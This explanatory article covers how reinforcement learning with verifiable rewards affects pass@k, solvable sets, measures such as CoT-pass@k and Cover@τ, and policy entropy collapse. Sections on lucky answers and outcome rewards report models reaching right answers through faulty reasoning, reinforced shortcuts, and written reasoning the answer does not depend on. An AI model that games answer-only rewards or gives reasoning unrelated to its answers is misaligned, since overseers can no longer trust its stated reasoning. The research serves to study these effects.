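# Pass@k narrowing and whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or elicits it

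## Pass@k, verifiable rewards and the question in dispute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Developers apply it after a model has learned from a large body of text, and it did much to produce "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. A model trained this way usually gets more problems right at the first attempt than the model it started from. Researchers disagree about whether the training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or can also give it abilities it lacked.

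Much of the evidence comes from letting the starting model and the trained model try each problem many times and counting the problems each solves at least once. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The starting model solved fewer problems than the trained one when each had a single attempt, but more when each had tens or hundreds.

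### How the training works

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. During pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the network's parameters over a very large collection of text so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The base model answers a question by drawing one token at a time from its predicted probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. It therefore has some probability of solving any given problem, such as 0.9 or 0.001.

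Researchers also use "base model" loosely for any model that reinforcement learning starts from, even one already trained to follow instructions or imitate a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues, for instance, started from purely pretrained models in mathematics but from instruction-tuned ones in coding and visual reasoning, where reinforcement learning on a purely pretrained model tends to be unstable.

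In RLVR, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to a problem whose answer can be checked. A program then checks each rollout, for example by comparing its final number with the known solution or by running its code against tests. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less, then moves on to the next batch of problems. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it must produce one itself before the algorithm can reinforce it. This differs from distillation, where a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger model.

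The reward is also coarse. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that a reward of this kind is zero at every token before the end of the answer. A rollout that reaches the right number through faulty working therefore gets the same credit as one with a sound derivation.

The commonest algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one problem and scores each against the rest of its group:

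advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rarer in their group. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.38 and the incorrect one gets about −2.65.

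But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Some implementations discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

How often a hard problem produces no learning signal in this way depends on the model's chance p of solving it. A group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that with groups of eight, 43% are all wrong at p = 0.10, 66% at p = 0.05, 92% at p = 0.01 and 98% at p = 0.002. Larger groups help, but with the 64 rollouts per question that DeepSeek used, a problem at p = 0.01 still yields an all-wrong group about 53% of the time. An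 all-wrong group supplies no correction, though as Zhou points out, it does not reward the wrong answers either. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters that all problems share.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, and with independent attempts,

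pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k standard. It took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The largest model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The formula makes this jump less surprising. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of only 0.005 per sample, and a hundred samples raise the chance of at least one success to about 39%.

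Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to come from samples. The obvious method is to draw n answers, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula above in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased result. They use instead

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections from the n samples that contain no correct answer. (If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, every selection contains a correct one and the value is 1.) Take ten samples with one correct, and k = 5. Exactly half of the possible selections of five include the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41, because it in effect allows the same wrong sample to come up twice. On average it comes out too low, and a test that used it would understate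 what a model can do with many attempts.

The estimator removes the bias, but when c is 0 it returns 0 for every k, whether the true success rate is zero or just small.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied answers help when only one has to be correct. Any comparison between two models at large k is therefore made at a particular temperature. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both models in their main tests.

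### How the curves can cross

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves each of five problems with probability 0.5 and each of the other five with probability 0.02. RLVR raises the probability to 0.95 on each of the five easier problems. It also raises it to 0.5 on two of the hard ones, but lowers it to zero on the remaining three.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
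|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.70 |

On one attempt, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model. It gains almost nothing after the first few attempts, because it solves seven problems quickly and never solves the other three. The base model keeps improving as its 2% chances accumulate, and the curves cross just after the 25th attempt. This pattern, in which training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k, is called pass@k narrowing. A model's solvable set is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. At 256 attempts, the base model's solvable set contains about ten problems and the trained model's contains seven.

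The average hides how individual problems changed. Two hard problems went from almost no chance of being solved to an even chance, which most users would consider a large improvement. The pass@256 column shows only the loss of the other three.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyzes mathematically whether such curves must cross and how often. One theorem bounds the number of crossings using the fraction of problems at or below each success rate. The pass@k curves can cross at most as many times as the difference between the two models' fractions changes sign as the success rate increases. In the example, the trained model has more problems below 0.02 (three against none) and never has a larger share below any higher rate, so the curves can cross at most once. Liu also shows that the loss occurs because problems share parameters. If each problem had its own parameters and training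 followed the exact average reward, no problem's success rate would fall.

Liu goes further and concludes that RLVR cannot widen the set of problems a model can solve at all. This conclusion deserves more caution because much of it is built into the proof's setup. The proof treats a model as a mixture of fixed solution strategies, each the only way to solve some problems, and assumes that training changes only their proportions. Under that assumption, training cannot add a strategy that the base model lacked.

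### Elicitation and creation

Elicitation increases the frequency of a behaviour that the base model already produces at a measurable rate, while creation adds one that the base model does not produce at any measurable rate. Ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish the two. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more consistently solves problems it used to solve occasionally.

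There is a mathematical reason to expect a good deal of elicitation. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the exact optimum of that objective. If p0(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and R(y) the reward, the ideal trained model gives y a probability proportional to

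p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A factor of 49 raises a success rate from 0.02 to 0.5. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however large the factor.

Real training departs from the ideal that the formula describes. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty when they compared algorithms, as do some other RLVR recipes. Zhou observes that the exact optimum would raise the success rate on every problem where that rate starts above zero. The optimum therefore could not produce the three losses in the example, and pass@k narrowing has to come from what the formula omits, such as the small number of rollouts per problem.

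Zero probability is also the wrong dividing line between elicitation and creation, because a language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to almost every sequence of tokens. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget. Some behaviours appear under ordinary sampling, while rarer ones appear only when the model is sampled many times. When training amplifies these rarer behaviours, Li and Liu call it elicitation, even if the benchmark score rises sharply. Other solutions require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that repeated sampling will not reliably get through. Li and Liu call it creation when training enables a model to reach these solutions, and they expect this mainly where reward is combined with search, tools, or feedback on individual steps.

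Elicitation and creation are better understood as two ends of a scale, and where a result falls on it depends on the number of attempts allowed. On one of the hard problems whose success rate per attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.5, the base model fails all eight of eight attempts about 85% of the time, so a researcher who allows only eight may well report that training created the ability to solve the problem. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly succeeds at least once, and the same change looks like elicitation. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, and by that standard nothing could count as new.

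Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary by unlimited attempts but measure it with 64. A problem that the base model solves once in 200 tries on average has about a 73% chance of going unsolved in 64. At the usual 95% confidence, 64 straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 4.6%, and 1,024 failures lower that limit to 0.3%. A claim that reinforcement learning created an ability is therefore hard to interpret without a stated sampling budget. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the budgets for the gains and losses they count.

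### Early signs and the two camps

The first hint of the pattern appeared in the paper that introduced GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model they had already tuned on worked mathematical solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. The researchers sampled many answers per problem from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the training had raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

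Majority voting takes the most frequent of the sampled answers, so it usually succeeds when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40%, the vote usually fails. If those figures change to 45% and 25%, it usually succeeds, but pass@k at large k is close to 1 in both cases. The DeepSeek researchers concluded that the gain seemed to come from bringing forward correct answers already among the model's samples "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They suspected that this result came from their own training setup, which used only questions from the earlier tuning stage and plain sampling with no search. The experiment was also not quite RLVR, since the reward came from a second model trained to predict correctness.

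A month later, however, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) reported in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning raised single-answer accuracy and pass@96 together, whereas training on worked solutions raised one while lowering the other. They still concluded that their models explored little beyond the solutions that the tuned models already produced. The two findings are compatible because a model needs no new ability to raise its success rate on a problem from 0.005 to 0.05, which takes pass@96 from about 0.38 to 0.99. Higher pass@k at one fixed k is evidence against narrowing, but it does not by itself show that reinforcement learning created new reasoning ability.

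*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps in the dispute. One sees RLVR as drawing out what pretraining had already encoded, and the other sees it as implanting new composite abilities. The paper sides with the second, arguing that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model assemble longer chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. Zhai and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning expands what models can do, the way forward is better algorithms and exploration, but if it mostly adds reliability, the base model sets the ceiling and money and effort should go into pretraining and data.

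The dispute bears on goals as well as abilities. In the sense relevant to AI safety, a system has a goal when it steers towards some outcome across varied situations, which is different from being able to reach that outcome. Li and Liu discuss only capabilities, and they describe reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model as reweighting what the model learned in pretraining. The same idea might extend to dispositions. If reinforcement learning only reweights, whatever a trained model tends to pursue may be something the base model already pursued some of the time. But if it can build behaviour that the base model never showed, it might also build new goals.

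## Whether a success at large k shows ability

Answers to mathematics problems are usually graded only on the final result, so a problem counts as solved if one attempt out of hundreds is right by luck. If base models benefit from such luck more than models trained with reinforcement learning do, their lead at large k may have little to do with reasoning.

### How lucky answers accumulate

Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but its faulty reasoning ends in the right number 1% of the time. This hardly affects pass@1. With k attempts, however, the chance of at least one lucky answer is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 15% at k = 16, 47% at k = 64 and 92% at k = 256. On a test made up entirely of such problems, the model would score a pass@256 of about 92% without being able to solve any of them.

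Many of the comparisons use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing blindly would be right once in a thousand tries, so they would get a correct answer on 23% of the problems at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024.

Models can do better than blind guessing. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an RLVR-trained 4-billion-parameter model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, whereas 64 different blind guesses would include the right AIME answer about 6% of the time. The researchers think the model had partly memorized answers during pretraining. The right answer was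 among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution jumped to the correct result with no valid derivation, compared with 63% of the problems where its reasoning was faulty in other ways.

This model had already been trained by reinforcement learning, so lucky answers inflate the scores of trained models too. On AIME 2024, its pass@1024 was 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound, 31.2 points lower than when only the answer had to be correct. The objection to pass@k narrowing therefore holds only if luck helps the base model more than the trained one.

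### Counting only sound solutions

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric called CoT-pass@k. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The metric uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

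Checking thousands of solutions by hand would cost too much, so the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning. They told it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and they report results for solutions that passed all three checks, a majority of them, or at least one.

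The measure is meant to catch correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, as in one solution that the judge rejected. In a problem about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues also publish results for each AIME problem, with a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, deciding by majority. Adding these up gives the number of problems, out of 30 in each year, that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts:

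| Test and criterion | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, answer only | 26 | 27 |
| AIME 2024, answer and reasoning | 15 | 23 |
| AIME 2025, answer only | 23 | 26 |
| AIME 2025, answer and reasoning | 9 | 23 |

The two models score nearly the same when only the answers are graded. When the reasoning must also be right, the trained model is well ahead, especially on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On one 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times, but the judge rejected its reasoning every time. The trained model gave the right answer 154 times, and the judge accepted its reasoning in 136 of them. On another problem, the judge accepted 978 of the trained model's 1,024 attempts and none of the base model's. If the verdicts are right, the success rate on that problem rose from probably below 0.3% to about 95%, which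 is close to the creation end of the scale.

### How far to trust the judge

Wen and colleagues manually checked cases where the base model occasionally got the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. They also repeated the AIME tests with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version of it as judges. Both were somewhat stricter than the original judge, but the gap between the base and trained models stayed about the same.

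The judges agreed less about the trained model's solutions than about the base model's. For correct AIME 2025 answers, the correlation between the majority verdicts of the original judge and gpt-oss-120b was 0.76 for the base model's reasoning and 0.66 for the trained model's. The researchers attribute this to the trained model making fewer and subtler mistakes, which a judge may miss. Missed mistakes would bias the measure in the trained model's favor. The rule against missing steps might do the same, because the base model writes much shorter solutions and may leave out steps that it got right.

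Luck can also affect CoT-pass@k, since a judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning will do so more often when there are more right answers to check. On one AIME 2024 problem, the trained model gave 483 right answers and the judge accepted one, while the base model gave four and the judge accepted none. If all of that reasoning was unsound and the judge accepted 1% of unsound solutions, the trained model would have a 99% chance of being credited with solving the problem, and the base model a 4% chance.

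Some of the trained model's lead is fragile for this reason. Of the 14 AIME 2025 problems that only the trained model solved with accepted reasoning, seven had five or fewer accepted solutions out of 1,024. But the trained model still leads if a problem counts as solved only when a model has at least six accepted solutions to it, by 20 problems to 11 on AIME 2024 and by 16 to 8 on AIME 2025. Occasional wrong acceptances are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

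Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand and found a valid solution for five of six AIME 2024 problems that their base model solved less than 5% of the time. Applying the same cutoff to Wen and colleagues' results gives a much lower share, 7 of 17. The two checks used different samples and graders, and neither set is large, so it is still uncertain how often base models reach correct AIME answers by luck.

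Wen and colleagues also tried a test that does not depend on the judge. They fine-tuned copies of the base model on solutions to the training problems. Copies given the RLVR-trained model's solutions came close to its pass@1 on AIME, while those given the base model's own solutions improved only a little. Even solutions the judge had marked as faulty helped if they came from late in RLVR. The RLVR-trained model's reasoning is evidently better on average, but this test cannot show that the base model would never have produced it.

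### Where the lead disappears

The trained model's advantage in CoT-pass@k lasts up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME tests, but not on the paper's other mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier, the base model catches up given enough attempts, even when its reasoning has to be correct. Wen and colleagues suggest that the problems are simple enough for the base model or that they were in its pretraining data, but cannot tell which. The trained model shows no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on mathematics problems with integer answers.

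The advantage also disappears when the starting model is already a strong reasoner. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B began as a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 on AIME. At large k, it scores about the same as the distilled model, whether or not the reasoning is checked.

The evidence that luck hides an expansion of ability in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems. It shows that answer-only pass@k can mislead, but not how much of the narrowing found elsewhere comes from luck.

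### Whether answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning

RLVR rewards a lucky answer as much as a properly derived one, so it is not obvious why it should improve reasoning at all. Wen and colleagues offer a proof that it does under certain conditions. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning on a problem is correct, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. Their central assumption is that α is larger than β. The average reward is then

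μ = pα + (1 − p)β

When the group of rollouts is large, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of (α − μ)/σ and incorrect reasoning an average advantage of (β − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because μ lies between β and α, the first advantage is positive and the second is negative. For example, if p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, then μ is 0.26 and the advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training should therefore make correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

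This is an average over all incorrect reasoning. In the same example, each solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets an advantage of +1.69, just like a sound one. A particular shortcut that works most of the time can therefore spread even while bad reasoning in general becomes rarer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce biases and false beliefs from pretraining in this way. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly nearly every time, but on those questions the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. When every answer to a question is right, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO learns nothing more from that question and the remaining errors in reasoning stay.

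Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that a model's answer can also be nearly independent of the reasoning it writes. They trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 automatically scored puzzle tasks. To test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the model's probability of giving its final answer changed. For their 3-billion-parameter model, dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training. On 18 tasks it ended close to zero, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy on such tasks. Dependence rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

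These results do not refute the theorem, which concerns cases where correct reasoning makes a right answer more likely. But they show that rising accuracy is poor evidence that the written reasoning has improved or that the model relies on it. The theorem also has limited bearing on whether training creates abilities, because it describes only how correct reasoning that the model already samples becomes more frequent.

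### Code as a test with little room for luck

Yue and colleagues answer the objection that correct answers at large k may be lucky guesses by testing models on programming tasks, where a program must pass a set of unit tests. Faulty reasoning can easily reach a correct number such as 480, but it will very rarely produce a working program. They found narrowing in code as well, so luck with short answers cannot fully explain it.

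The reply defends the mathematics results less well, because narrowing in code does not show how much luck contributes to AIME scores. Results in code are also mixed. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and found higher pass@k after RLVR on most of them. Skywork-OR1-7B, which started from the same distilled model, kept its lead over that model on the sixth version up to 1,024 attempts. The whole difference at large k came from medium and hard problems. Guessing is largely excluded in code, but some trained models still narrow and others do not, so the disagreement must come from the models, training recipes and problems.

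Success is even less likely to come from luck in formal mathematics. *Rewarding the Unlikely (2025)* evaluates GRPO on theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof.

### How many attempts are too many

Another objection would apply even if every correct answer came with flawless reasoning. Critics of Yue and colleagues' comparison argue that a success at large k need not reflect anything the model has learned, because even random tokens would spell out a solution given enough attempts. For example, a network trained to do arithmetic still gives the word "duck" some tiny probability after "2 + 2 =", but that word does not come from the arithmetic procedure it learned. As k grows, the samples first include unusual results of what the model has learned and eventually include noise, and pass@k counts a correct answer from either as a success.

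In code, researchers use far too few attempts for chance to explain a success. If a vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random produces a particular 100-token program about once in 10^500 attempts. Even if a great many programs are acceptable, 1,024 attempts are too few to find one by chance. For a three-digit answer, however, lucky guesses become likely enough to matter within a few hundred attempts.

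A rare success can also consist entirely of steps the model has learned. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, and would need some 730,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. It is fair to say that the base model could already do every step, but for anyone limited to a realistic number of attempts, the trained model can do something new.

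No single k suits every test. The value should be low enough that chance alone would rarely succeed. For AIME, that means closer to 100 than to 1,000 unless someone checks the reasoning. For a claim about elicitation, k should also be comparable to the total number of rollouts used on each problem during training, because training could have found and reinforced a solution that the base model finds in that many attempts. For example, 32 rollouts per problem on each of 30 passes through the data would give 960 attempts.

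Researchers use very different values of k. Zhou measures coverage at k = 256 and interprets it only alongside pass@1. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering (2026)* uses k = 8 to measure whether reasoning ability expands, partly to save computation. At k = 8, a 1% chance of a lucky answer per attempt adds only about eight percentage points, but eight attempts are too few to tell whether training elicited reasoning or created it.

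### Requiring a minimum success rate

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose requiring a minimum success rate instead of a single success. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If one model solves every problem half the time and another always solves half the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's Cover@τ is 100% at τ = 0.2 and 0% at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 50% at both thresholds.

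They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, all success-rate thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards zero, and at k = 256 about 92% of it falls on thresholds below 1%. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures what a model does very rarely, where lucky answers matter most.

Dragoi and colleagues applied both measures to the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to several versions of it that they trained by RLVR. The test set for one type of probability problem had only 30 different answers, so 89 blind guesses per problem would solve about 95% of the problems. The starting model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. On a harder version that differed from the training problems, the starting model did much better than the trained models at large k and at τ below 1%, but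 its coverage fell sharply once τ reached 2.5%.

Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those in training, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. But on a separate integration task, one RLVR variant did worse than the starting model at both thresholds.

Cover@τ is still based only on final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so a shortcut that works reliably passes at any threshold. Its results also depend on the choice of τ. At τ = 0.2, a problem whose success rate rises from 2% to 50% counts as newly covered, although the model could already solve it occasionally and training only elicited that ability. A high threshold is useful for measuring what a model can do dependably, but it cannot separate elicitation from creation. To do that,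 researchers have to examine problems with initial success rates near zero and rule out lucky answers, either by checking the reasoning or by using tasks that are very hard to pass by chance.

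## Policy entropy collapse during training

A base model solves more problems as k grows only because its attempts differ. During RLVR, a model's attempts often become more alike, which could explain why its pass@k curve flattens early. Researchers track this change with policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

### What entropy measures

At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a some probability p(a). The entropy at that position is

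H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens and the logarithm is natural. If only two tokens are possible and each has probability 0.5, H is 0.693. It falls to 0.325 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.056 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one token is certain. Policy entropy is the average of H over all positions in answers that the model itself writes, usually to its training problems. In entropy collapse, this average drops towards zero early in training.

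If policy entropy were zero, the model would write the same answer to a problem every time, so pass@k would equal pass@1 for every k. Collapsed models still vary their answers. An average entropy of 0.018 nats per token, which is typical after a collapse, adds up to 18 nats over a 1,000-token answer, equivalent to an even choice among about 66 million texts. Much of this variety may be in wording, though, and entropy does not separate differences in wording from differences in approach.

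### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. The standard runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

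When they plotted accuracy R on held-out problems against entropy H, the points lay close to the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are two numbers fitted to each combination of model and training data. The relation predicts a ceiling: when H reaches zero, R can rise no further than b − a. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, for instance, accuracy is 29% at an entropy of 0.6, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. By the time entropy is down to 0.1, fewer than three percentage points are left to gain.

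Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict performance over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the coefficients a and b changed smoothly with model size, so small models could be used to predict the final performance of larger ones.

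A close fit does not show that the loss of entropy caused the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and a two-parameter curve will fit many pairs of series like that. A model that learns to give the right answer 95% of the time instead of 50% will usually lose entropy as a result. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or with training answers that the model had not written. The ceiling also applies to accuracy, so it does not by itself limit the solvable set.

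### Why entropy falls

The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and the others less likely. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step, starting with how a small change Δz(a) in each logit affects entropy. The change in entropy is approximately minus the covariance between log p(a) and Δz(a). This covariance is positive, and entropy therefore falls, when the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely.

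The next step is to put in the change that training actually makes. Basic policy-gradient training, of which GRPO is an elaboration, changes each logit by η p(a) A(a), which gives the formula in Cui and colleagues' paper:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log p(a), p(a) A(a) )

Here ΔH is the change in entropy at one position after one update, η is the learning rate, p(a) is the probability of token a before the update, and A(a) is its advantage, meaning how far the reward after choosing it exceeds the average. The covariance is over tokens sampled from the model. When likely tokens lead to above-average reward, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

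If the two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only the likely one leads to a right answer, the average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. With a learning rate of 1 (far too large in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic simple), the likely token's logit rises by 0.09 and the other's falls by 0.09. The likely token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.915, and entropy drops from 0.325 to 0.291. If only the rare token leads to a right answer, the likely token's probability instead falls to 0.883 and entropy rises to 0.362.

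The first case is more common because a pretrained model's high-probability answers are correct more often than its low-probability ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, confirmed that one base model generally gave its correct answers higher probability than its incorrect ones before training. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance through a GRPO run and found that it stayed positive and shrank as the fall in entropy slowed. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, so easy problems seem to increase the model's certainty most. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, some of that certainty probably carries over to problems it cannot yet solve.

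*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also covers how wrong answers affect entropy. Penalizing a likely token in a wrong answer raises entropy, because its probability shifts to the alternatives, while penalizing an unlikely token lowers it. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it keep outweighing those that raise it.

Hao and colleagues also found a weakness in how Cui and colleagues apply their formula. The formula holds at a single position, but Cui and colleagues compute the covariance over tokens from many positions and problems. On three models, the rank correlation between that estimate and the actual change in entropy was only 0.04 to 0.08. For Hao and colleagues' own estimate, which also accounts for the entropy at each position, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.72. This criticism doesn't undermine the explanation of why entropy falls,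 but it shows that an individual token's covariance is a poor guide to how much that token contributes to the change.

### Keeping entropy up

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse in reinforcement learning is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Cui and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. Small coefficients had almost no effect, a coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

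*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, loosens GRPO's limit on how far updates can raise a token's probability. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep these stable, it stops pushing a token upwards once its probability has grown by more than 20% since the rollouts were sampled. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, a change known as Clip-Higher, which gives rare tokens in correct answers more room to grow.

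The researchers left the lower limit at 20%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. Jin and colleagues saw this in training. When they loosened the lower limit to 28%, entropy collapsed further than under any other clipping rule they tried, because rare tokens in wrong answers lost more of their probability.

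DAPO adds its changes to GRPO one at a time, starting from Qwen2.5-32B. Clip-Higher raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, and the whole set of changes raised it from 30% to 50%. These figures are averages over 32 attempts, so they measure pass@1. When Wen and colleagues counted final answers on AIME, they found no narrowing in the finished model. Clip-Higher may have contributed, but nobody can tell without a plain GRPO model for comparison.

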